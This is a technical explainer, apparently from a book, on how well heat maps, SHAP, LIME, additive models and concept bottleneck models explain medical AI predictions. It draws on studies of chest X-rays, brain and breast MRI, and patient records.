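A heat map that explains a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and redrawing the map after each step. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation, which produces a sharp drawing of the object by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that traces outlines in any picture.

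With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative attributions broke down almost as soon as the researchers randomised the last layers. But people usually look at the strength of the colour, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers. This is because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the shapes in the picture show through even when the gradients are meaningless.

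Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise without learning any real connection between images and categories. When the images were handwritten digits, maps made with integrated gradients still showed a recognisable digit. An analyst who saw only such a map could have mistaken it for a legitimate explanation.

The result of this kind of test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network but not for the random one. Arun and colleagues ran a version on their X-rays. A method passed if randomising the network changed a patient's map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would.

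| Method | Beat the average location | Changed enough, pneumothorax | Changed enough, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | No | No | No |
| XRAI | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Yes | Yes |

XRAI was best at locating disease but failed the randomisation test on both sets of X-rays, while Grad-CAM passed on both but located disease less well. Guided backpropagation also passed on X-rays, so its failure on photographs may be due as much to the photographs and the pass mark as to the method.

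Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way. A program that coloured squares according to the last digits of the weights would pass without explaining anything.

Arun and colleagues also compared the maps of two separately trained networks with the same design. On a scale where identical maps score 1, the similarity for pneumothorax ranged from 0.176 to 0.643, depending on the method. Equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and faithful maps of them should then differ, so low similarity is not necessarily a weakness, as Arun and colleagues treat it.

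### Removing what the map marks

Deletion and insertion tests come closer to measuring what a network used. In a deletion test, software removes parts of the image, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records the network's probability for the diagnosis after each removal. If the map's order is right, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the parts in the same order, so a good map produces a large area.

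Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out that the probability in such tests may fall because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, not because the missing part was evidence. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much this matters for breast MRI. They trained a network on scans of single breasts to distinguish no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly and had an AUC of 0.81 for malignant lesions.

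Their network was a transformer, which divides each image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. This allowed the researchers to remove a patch in four ways. They could paint it far blacker or far whiter than anything in the scans, paint it with the darkest value in the same scan, or leave it out of the exchange so that it had no influence at all. They tested seven heat-map methods and also removed patches in random order. These are the areas under the deletion curve for three of the methods, where lower is better:

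| Order of removal | Extreme black | Scan's darkest value | Extreme white | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

When the researchers blacked out patches, the maps' order did about as well as random order. A few black patches probably disrupt the network wherever they are, so the order hardly matters. When the researchers left the patches out instead, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which tracks how information moves between patches, both did far better than random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider leaving patches out the most principled way to remove them. Researchers who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps was any good.

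Even with patches left out, which method ranked first depended on the test. Gradient attention rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of removals (0.110 compared with 0.117), and Grad-CAM was slightly better at insertion (0.637 compared with 0.621). These differences are smaller than the margins of error. Grad-CAM did well partly because it draws a separate map for each diagnosis. When the researchers averaged its maps over the three diagnoses, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for random order.

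The methods that draw a separate map for each diagnosis had quite different average deletion scores, but looking at the maps would not have revealed this. In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, all of these methods highlighted the lesion.

### Better location without better faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues measured both location and faithfulness. They used 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients, each with a meningioma, a glioma or a pituitary tumour. Radiologists had outlined every tumour. The researchers trained two versions of the same network to name the kind of tumour. One used only the usual loss, and the other added a term that penalised the network if flipping or cropping an image did not flip or crop its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Neither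 version was trained on the outlines.

They repeated the experiment five times, each time testing on different patients, and averaged the results.

| Measure | Better if | Usual loss | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tumour type | Higher | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hottest point inside the tumour | Higher | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heat inside the tumour | Higher | 11.2% | 18.0% |
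| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The extra term moved the maps towards the tumours. The last three measures should all have improved if the maps had also become more faithful, but one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. For meningioma alone, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 while insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. The changes in the overall insertion and deletion scores are no larger than the typical variation between the five rounds, so they may be noise. The study also used only one set of images, one network design and one random seed. Because it compares maps from two different networks, the extra term may have changed what the network used as well as how its map looked.

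The pituitary tumours are the clearest example of heat maps scoring well on faithfulness but poorly on location. The usual network identified 94.9% of these tumours correctly, but the hottest point of its map lay inside the tumour in only 7.1% of cases. Yet these maps were the most faithful by the deletion test, with a score of 0.07. One possible reason is that the network used something outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this collection can be identified from the anatomy and the choice of MRI slice, even without the tumour. Another possibility is that almost any damage to the image changes the network's diagnosis from "pituitary" to something else, which would give a low score whatever the order of removal. A comparison with random order, as in the breast study, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

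### Why a location is not a reason

Suppose a map passes all these tests and colours the feverish woman's lower right lung. The doctor now knows which part of the X-ray raised the score, but not which property of that part did so. A network that used the white patch would produce the same map as one that used the detector grain within it. A doctor who sees colour over the patch is likely to assume that the network used what she would have used, such as the air bronchogram, but the map doesn't show that it did.

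Heat maps can also leave it unclear whether a region counted for or against the diagnosis. Grad-CAM shows only what raised the score, and many other maps show how much a region mattered but not in which direction. Integrated gradients gives each pixel a positive or negative sign. In a retinal photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues show, the edges of the lesions caused by diabetes raised the score and their interiors lowered it. The researchers concluded that the network focused on the boundaries, a pattern that a map colouring the whole lesion would have hidden.

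Some of a clinician's best reasons for a diagnosis are normal findings, such as a heart of normal size. If a map coloured the heart, she couldn't tell whether the network had used the heart's size, its sharp edge or a pacemaker wire crossing it. She also couldn't tell whether the heart mattered only in combination with something else. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

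### Evidence spread across the image

A heat map works best when the evidence is in one place. Suppose each of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 grid contributes between 0.030 and 0.048 to a *z* of 1.9. If the colour scale starts at zero, the whole image is highlighted and no location stands out. If the scale runs from the smallest contribution to the largest, as in some software, one cell turns bright red and another dark blue. The red cell looks decisive, but removing its contribution would lower the probability only from 87.0% to 86.4%. A single cell that contributed the whole 1.9 could produce the same red spot, but removing its contribution would lower the probability to 50%.

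Colour scales usually adjust to each image, so the brightness of a spot doesn't show how high the model's score is. The spot can be just as red for a patient with a score of 0.05 as for one with a score of 0.95.

Heat maps are also harder to test when the evidence is spread thinly across an image. If several regions carry the same information, removing one barely changes the model's output, so even an accurate map can do badly on a deletion test. In the race experiments, no single square of the X-ray was essential, so a map that highlighted one square would have wrongly suggested that the model depended on it.

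A diagnosis of "no lesion" depends on the whole breast looking normal. In Poolpol and colleagues' example of such a scan, the heat-map methods highlighted different places. Even Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which had almost the same average faithfulness scores, produced noticeably different maps for this patient.

### What heat maps are good for

Heat maps are most useful for finding gross errors quickly. A bright spot on a side marker or outside the body is a good reason to investigate a classifier, however accurate it is. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the side markers, but the evidence that the classifier relied on them came from swapping the markers.

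Developers have found other faults in this way. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This led them to a flaw in the network's design. They also found that a network that classified questions used the name "Charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question. Selvaraju and colleagues report that a sharper version of Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers.

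The absence of a suspicious spot is much weaker evidence about whether the model uses a shortcut, because a shortcut can lie inside the lesion, as detector grain does, or be spread too thinly to produce a spot. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also warns against drawing several kinds of map and choosing the one that matches clinical intuition, because this hides disagreement between the maps that might have revealed a problem.

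A heat map can also point a reader to a part of the image that deserves a second look. For this purpose, the map only has to mark the right place, even if it does not accurately reflect how the network reached its diagnosis. Whether this makes clinicians more accurate has to be tested in studies of clinicians. Heat maps work better for a large area of consolidation than for a small nodule. Their main advantage is that nobody has to outline the disease on thousands of training images. Where such outlines exist, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease directly, because their network did this better than any of the eight heat-map methods.

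## Importance scores for patient records

A heat map scores parts of an image, and a doctor has to guess what the network found there. Many diagnostic models take laboratory results and vital signs instead of images, so each score belongs to a named measurement. If the software prints "lactate +0.15", the doctor knows the score is for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. She may still misread the 0.15, because it depends on choices that the printout may not show.

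### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used this rule to define SHAP, now a very common method for explaining predictions from patient records. In SHAP, the team is a patient's measurements, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for that patient and a base value, the average output when the model has none of the patient's measurements.

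Software adds the measurements one at a time and credits each with the change in output that follows. That change can depend on which measurements came earlier, so the score is an average over every possible order:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of measurements, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out measurement *i*. |*S*| is the size of the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only the measurements in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the measurements in which exactly the measurements in *S* come before *i*.

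Suppose a model estimates risk from two measurements, A and B. Its estimate is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.60 with both.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The scores add up to 0.50, the whole difference between 0.60 and 0.10. Alone, A raises the risk by 0.20 and B by 0.10, which together would bring it to only 0.40. The remaining 0.20 comes from their interaction, and the averaging gives half of it to each. The scores don't show this, because a second model that gave 0.40 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.60 with both would also have scores of 0.30 and 0.20, but no interaction. If A is low blood pressure and B is high lactate, a doctor would want to know whether the combination adds risk beyond their separate effects.

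A feature's effects can also cancel out in its score. If B raises the risk by 0.10 when added first but lowers it by 0.10 when added after A, its score is zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and non-zero for one that is irrelevant.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive importance scores with a particular set of desirable properties. One is that a feature's score can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, regardless of the other features. But the scores are uniquely determined only after someone has decided how to define the model's output when measurements are missing.

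### What "not known" means

Most models can't run with missing measurements, so the software fills the gaps with values from reference patients. To find the model's output for lactate alone, it might keep this patient's lactate, take all her other values from each of 100 reference patients in turn, and average the 100 outputs.

The choice of reference patients can change the sign of a score. If the model is a weighted sum and values are borrowed as above, a measurement's score is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the reference average. Suppose each extra unit of lactate adds 0.05 to the risk, and the patient's lactate is 4. Lactate scores +0.15 if the reference patients are outpatients with an average of 1, but −0.05 if they are intensive care patients with an average of 5, even though the patient, the model and its output are the same. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*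 (2026) notes that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point.

Correlated measurements raise a further problem. Creatinine and urea, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model ignores urea and gives a risk of 0.60 if creatinine is high and 0.10 if it is not. Half of all patients have high creatinine, half have high urea, and 90% of those with high urea also have high creatinine. The base value is 0.35, and a patient with high values of both gets 0.60. To fill in the measurements it leaves out, the software can borrow values from any reference patient, or only from those who resemble her in the measurements it has kept.

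| Source of the missing values | Creatinine's score | Urea's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any reference patient | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only similar patients | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With the second approach, urea gets a score even though the model doesn't use it, because high urea makes high creatinine more likely. The first approach avoids this but can create impossible patient records, for example by combining one person's systolic blood pressure with another's higher diastolic pressure. The score then depends on how the model handles records unlike any in its training data.

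Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, because the first approach describes the model and the second describes relationships in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend the first for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer the second for risk management. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the second approach, then suggested the first as a shortcut when features are independent. Features in medical data seldom are, so a reader needs to know which approach produced a score.

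### LIME and repeated runs

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model that approximates the original model near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

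To produce such a list, software makes many randomly altered copies of the patient's record and runs the original model on each. It then looks for a short weighted sum, *g*, that comes as close as possible to the original model, *f*, on those copies. It does this by minimising

loss = Σ *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², where *π*(*z*) = e^(−*D*² / *σ*²)

The sum runs over the copies *z*, and *D* is the distance between a copy and the patient's own record, so similar copies count most. The weights in *g* are the explanation. Unlike SHAP scores, they don't have to add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a base value.

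The width of the neighbourhood, *σ*, affects the weights. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises with lactate up to 4 and is flat above that, and the patient's lactate is 8. In a narrow neighbourhood the risk doesn't change, so lactate gets a weight of zero. A wide neighbourhood includes copies with lactate below 4, so the weight becomes positive.

Repeated runs can differ because each one uses a new random set of copies. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned of several sources of uncertainty. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used 120 cases to test how much explanations change when numerical measurements are grouped into ranges. With five or more ranges, grouping changed LIME's scores no more than rerunning it on the same data did. The top-ranked features stayed the same throughout,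 so the instability mostly affected lower-ranked features.

SHAP scores can also vary between runs. An exact calculation for a model with 20 measurements needs 524,288 sets for each measurement, so software usually samples the sets and the reference patients. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated SHAP on the same cases, using 100 reference records each time. For one type of network predicting diabetes from eight measurements, in a dataset of 392 people, the leading feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs, but the top three differed by more than the researchers' threshold in 30% of comparisons. On a larger set of credit records, the leading feature stayed first in only about 70% of runs.

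Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random reference records with a fixed summary of them. The scores became much more stable, but they often moved further from those calculated with the full set of records. On the smaller datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, as one would expect if equally accurate models can rely on different features. A hospital that only reruns SHAP on one trained model would miss the variation caused by retraining.

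### What the scores cannot reveal about a model

Even perfectly stable scores may not show how a model behaves. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) examined what someone can infer from the scores alone, such as whether a slightly higher potassium would raise or lower a given patient's predicted risk. They treated a rule for answering such questions like a diagnostic test, with a sensitivity and a specificity. A coin toss has 50% of each, for a total of 100%. They proved that, under three conditions, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total.

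Two of the conditions concern the explanation method. It must be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for a baseline. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two models. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The third condition is that the possible models include some, as neural networks do, whose output can change sharply near one patient without changing much elsewhere.

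A positive importance score for a measurement does not mean that lowering the measurement would lower the predicted risk. Suppose a model's only input is potassium, its average output for the reference patients is 0.10, and a patient with a potassium of 6.0 gets 0.40. Completeness requires potassium's score to be the difference, 0.30. If the predicted risk climbs steadily with potassium, lowering the patient's potassium to 5.9 might reduce the output to 0.38. A second model could be identical except for a narrow peak in risk just below 6.0, so that the same change raises the output to 0.45. If none of the reference patients falls within the peak, both models have the same average and give potassium the same score.

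The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads for every model. If a doctor knows that the model is a plain weighted sum, she can recover the weight. In the lactate example, she would divide the score of 0.15 by the difference of 3 to get 0.05. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, a doctor can enter a potassium of 5.9 and see what the model returns.

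LIME's scores needn't be complete, so this theorem doesn't cover them. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader test, under which an explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model could be. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and a counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. The explanations become informative under further conditions, such as limits on the model's complexity. Correlation between features can make single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions, according to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features instead.

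### How often methods disagree on medical data

In recent medical studies, agreement between methods ranges from almost none to nearly complete. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one measurement among patients and records how much accuracy falls. The highest correlation between any two methods was 0.11, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because SHAP and LIME score measurements by their effect on the model's output, while permutation importance scores them by their effect on its accuracy.

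For models that stage hepatitis C, *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME shared one to four of their top five features. The average was 4.0 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but only 2.5 for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Two lists of five picked at random from a dozen measurements would share about two.

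In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, by contrast, both methods ranked the same three features highest: the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, diabetes and age. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports strong agreement among three methods for predictions of death in intensive care. For a model of time to discharge, whose predictions changed little with any measurement, the methods agreed on the main features but not on the minor ones. Methods seem to agree best when a few measurements dominate, which is not the case for a diagnosis built from many weak associations.

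Agreement between SHAP and LIME is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's equation produces Shapley values if the copies are weighted in a particular way, although the hepatitis study describes the two methods as working completely differently. Both methods also commonly alter measurements without accounting for how those measurements vary together, so both can be wrong for the same reason.

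A feature's importance score can change when the model changes. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* used records from British general practices to explain a prediction for one patient with lung cancer. LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 when the model was trained on data balanced between people with and without the disease, and 0.01 when the data were not balanced. The difference may be largely one of scale, because balancing the data raises the predicted probability of a rare disease, and a small change in log-odds moves a probability of 50% about fifteen times as far as it moves one of 1.7%.

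### Mistaking a score for a cause or a treatment target

Importance scores describe the output of a model that learned associations. A high score beside a measurement therefore doesn't show that the measurement is making the patient ill, or that correcting it would help, although a clinician may easily draw either conclusion.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In the paper's simulation, 15% of people have diabetes, which adds 40 to the glucose reading, and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. By the paper's formula, someone with a reading of 125 has a 96% chance of diabetes after eating 20 g of carbohydrate, but only a 3% chance after eating 60 g, because the meal accounts for more of the reading. More carbohydrate therefore gets a negative score, which a reader could mistake for evidence that a large breakfast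 protects against diabetes.

In a second simulation, a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but SHAP gives it a negative score. Body-mass index also raises glucose directly, so once the model has the glucose reading, a high index makes diabetes a less likely explanation for that reading. Martin and Haufe correct both scores by using a diagram of what causes what in the calculation. But someone has to supply the diagram, usually from expert knowledge, because it cannot in general be worked out from the data alone.

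Treatment can produce the same confusion. The mortality model described above predicted a 95% risk of death for an intensive care patient who died. The main contributors included a fall in average blood pressure from 75 to 52 and the use of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Deleting the drug from the record might lower the predicted risk, but stopping the drug could kill the patient. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models, warns that drug doses, lactate and mechanical ventilation may reflect how ill patients are or how doctors are treating them.

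Published work sometimes encourages the mistake. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, another review, suggests that SHAP plots can help clinicians identify "actionable intervention targets". In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 to statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", and the feedback included praise for their "actionable guidance for patient counseling". Such a statement may be true of the model's output, but it would take a clinical trial to show whether lowering the patient's cholesterol has that effect. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, correctly states that a high score for embryo quality is not evidence that changing it would change the chance of a live birth.

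### Finding errors in records and models

Scores are better suited to catching mistakes in the record. If a nurse types a lactate of 40 instead of 4.0, lactate may well rise to the top of the list, and a doctor who checks the record will see why, though an ordinary range check would also catch that error. Scores are more useful when the wrong value is plausible, such as a high creatinine that belongs to another patient. The doctor may notice that a sign of kidney failure is driving the prediction for someone whose kidneys are healthy.

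An implausible feature can also reveal a fault in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. This is hard to notice in the raw data but obvious when the number appears in a list of reasons for a prediction. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, SHAP linked more severe anxiety and self-harm to less severe suicidal thoughts. The researchers suspected that this reflected how clinicians documented complicated visits, not the patients' condition.

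A doctor who spots such a problem can correct the entry and run the model again, or ask its developers to retrain it without the suspect feature. As with heat maps, a list with nothing odd in it doesn't rule out a shortcut.

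## Models built to use named findings or past cases

SHAP and LIME describe a finished model from the outside, and their scores can mislead. A developer can instead build a model whose own steps use things a clinician recognises, such as measurements, named findings or earlier patients. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that serious decisions in medicine and criminal justice should rest on such models. She reasons that no separate explanation can match a black box in every case, because one that did could replace it. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases and wrong for the rest, a user who can't tell when it is wrong has little reason to trust it in any case. Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate.

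Most of these models are only partly readable, though, and how much accuracy they lose depends a good deal on whether their input is records or images.

### One curve for each measurement

A points score is easy to read, but one that adds the same number of points for every fever treats 38°C and 42°C alike. An additive risk model gives each measurement a curve instead:

log-odds of death = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(temperature) + … + *g*(age, cancer) + …

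Each curve converts a value into points, and the model adds up the points. A few terms depend on two measurements, such as age and cancer, and developers can draw these as coloured grids. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so *b* alone corresponds to the overall death rate.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built such a model from the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. It has 46 curves and ten terms for pairs. Of these patients, 10.9% died, so *b* is about −2.11. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 points, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If a patient has both and nothing else raises or lowers the risk, the total is at least −0.76, which means at least a 32% chance of death. A doctor can check the sum and dispute either curve.

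The records came from a mid-1990s project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Another program, which learned if-then rules from the same data, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. Using the rule to decide who could stay at home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk of dying.

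The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same association. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what similar associations the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might have received unusually intensive care, and a network could then have treated pregnancy as protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, a plain weighted sum. That model had learned the asthma association too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

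Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again in the asthma term of their additive model. They could remove the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had missed. Caruana (2022) also lists heart disease and an obstructed airway. Other curves revealed quirks in the records. The heart-rate curve, for example, had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, meaning that nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal.

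A curve does not show why a finding lowers the predicted risk. Doctors had to explain the asthma result, and the researchers only suspect a similar explanation for chest pain. Whether a term needs correcting also depends on what the model is for. In his 2022 slides, Caruana calls the original model suitable for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

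Correcting a model can lower its measured accuracy. Patients with asthma in the old records did survive more often, so a corrected model will predict their outcomes less accurately on a test set from the same records. Removing asthma from the data and retraining may not solve the problem, because the records also contain wheezing, and the model could partly rely on that instead.

Additive models become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues also built one with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning. The six largest terms all concerned drugs used in cancer treatment and together added 1.54 points, which multiplied the odds by 4.7. But raising the probability from the average of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.9 points, so more than two-thirds of the increase came from other terms. The researchers estimate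 that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, which may still be far more than a doctor can weigh at the bedside.

Developers can make brevity part of the training. Rudin describes software that builds points scores by minimising

loss = average prediction error + λ × number of measurements used

where each measurement is worth a whole number of points from −10 to 10. A larger λ produces a shorter score. Finding the best score is a hard computation, and one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months attempting it by hand.

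Additive models and points scores both need inputs that already mean something. In the pneumonia records, the inputs included findings from each chest X-ray, such as a collapsed lung. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel.

### Mapping the retina before diagnosing it

A network can supply the named inputs itself. EBioMedicine's *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment* describes a system of this kind, which De Fauw and colleagues at Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google's DeepMind published in 2018. It reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the layers of the retina. One network maps the abnormal features on the scan, and a second uses this map to return a diagnosis and one of four recommendations: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation. The system covers more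 than 50 conditions and reportedly performed as well as or better than experts.

An ophthalmologist can compare the map with the scan. If the first network has marked a shadow as fluid, she can see the mistake and distrust a diagnosis that depends on fluid. The second network works from this map, whereas a heat map is made after the diagnosis and may misrepresent it. If the second network receives nothing else, grain from the scanner can affect the diagnosis only by changing the map. A hospital that bought a new scanner might need to retrain only the first network.

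Both stages are still deep networks, so the ophthalmologist can't tell why the first stage marked a certain spot as fluid. She may agree with the whole map and still not know why the second stage recommended an urgent referral, because a detailed map contains thousands of small differences in shape and position, and the recommendation could depend on weak associations with any of them.

*iERM*, a 2023 study, compared a two-stage system with an ordinary classifier for grading epiretinal membrane, a thin sheet of tissue that grows over the retina. The two-stage system was more accurate on the researchers' own data and on two external datasets, and it performed comparably to retinal specialists. However, it had also learned from maps based on expert knowledge, which the ordinary classifier had not, so the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from the two-stage design.

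### Correcting a finding on a knee X-ray

A concept bottleneck model reduces the intermediate step to a short list of scores for named findings. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade osteoarthritis, a disease in which joints gradually break down, from 36,369 knee X-ray records. The first network, *g*, scores ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. A much smaller network, *f*, turns those scores into a grade from 0 to 3:

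findings = *g*(X-ray)

grade = *f*(findings)

Because *f* never receives the X-ray, it can use only the ten scores. Training requires radiologists to label the findings as well as the grade, but the trained model needs only the X-ray.

Koh and colleagues trained the two networks in three ways. In the joint method, they adjusted both at once to lower

loss = error in the grade + λ × errors in the findings

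They also ran the experiment on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour in place of clinical findings. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical error but give extra weight to large errors.

| Method | What *f* learns from | Knee error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The labelled findings | 0.435 | 24.0% |
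| Sequential | The scores of a finished *g* | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | The scores of *g* while both are learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end network | No findings | 0.441 | 17.5% |

A radiologist can correct the model's findings. If it has mistaken a blemish on the image for a bone spur, she can set the spur score to zero, and *f* will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the recorded readings. Replacing only two of the ten scores reduced the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

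Corrections didn't always help. When the researchers set λ to 0.01, the joint model put so little weight on the findings that its scores drifted away from their clinical meanings, and correcting them increased the error slightly. The independent model did best once all ten findings were correct. Without corrections, it did a little worse than the others because *f* had never learned from the imperfect scores of *g*. Corrections also helped less when *f* was replaced with a plain weighted sum, which is easier to interpret, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

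Osteoarthritis suits this design because radiologists assign the grade from findings like these. However, *ClinNet* (2026) notes considerable disagreement over grades, both between readers and between repeat readings by the same reader, especially in early disease. A radiologist who overrides a finding may therefore be replacing one debatable judgement with another.

The bottleneck makes the findings easier to locate. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the same ten findings from the internal values of the end-to-end network, the average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. But *g* is still a deep network, so a radiologist who sees a high score for bone spurs can't tell which properties of the image produced it.

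### What a finding's score can hide

A score can also carry information about something other than the finding it is named after. Suppose the model gives bone spurs a score of 0.92 on X-rays from a specialist clinic, where most patients have severe disease, and 0.98 on X-rays from elsewhere. A radiologist would read both as "spurs present", but the second network can learn that 0.92 goes with the clinic and assign a higher grade. The bottleneck has then let through a shortcut labelled as a medical finding, a problem known as leakage.

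*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage by how much the exact scores reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis for someone who already has the yes-or-no findings:

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

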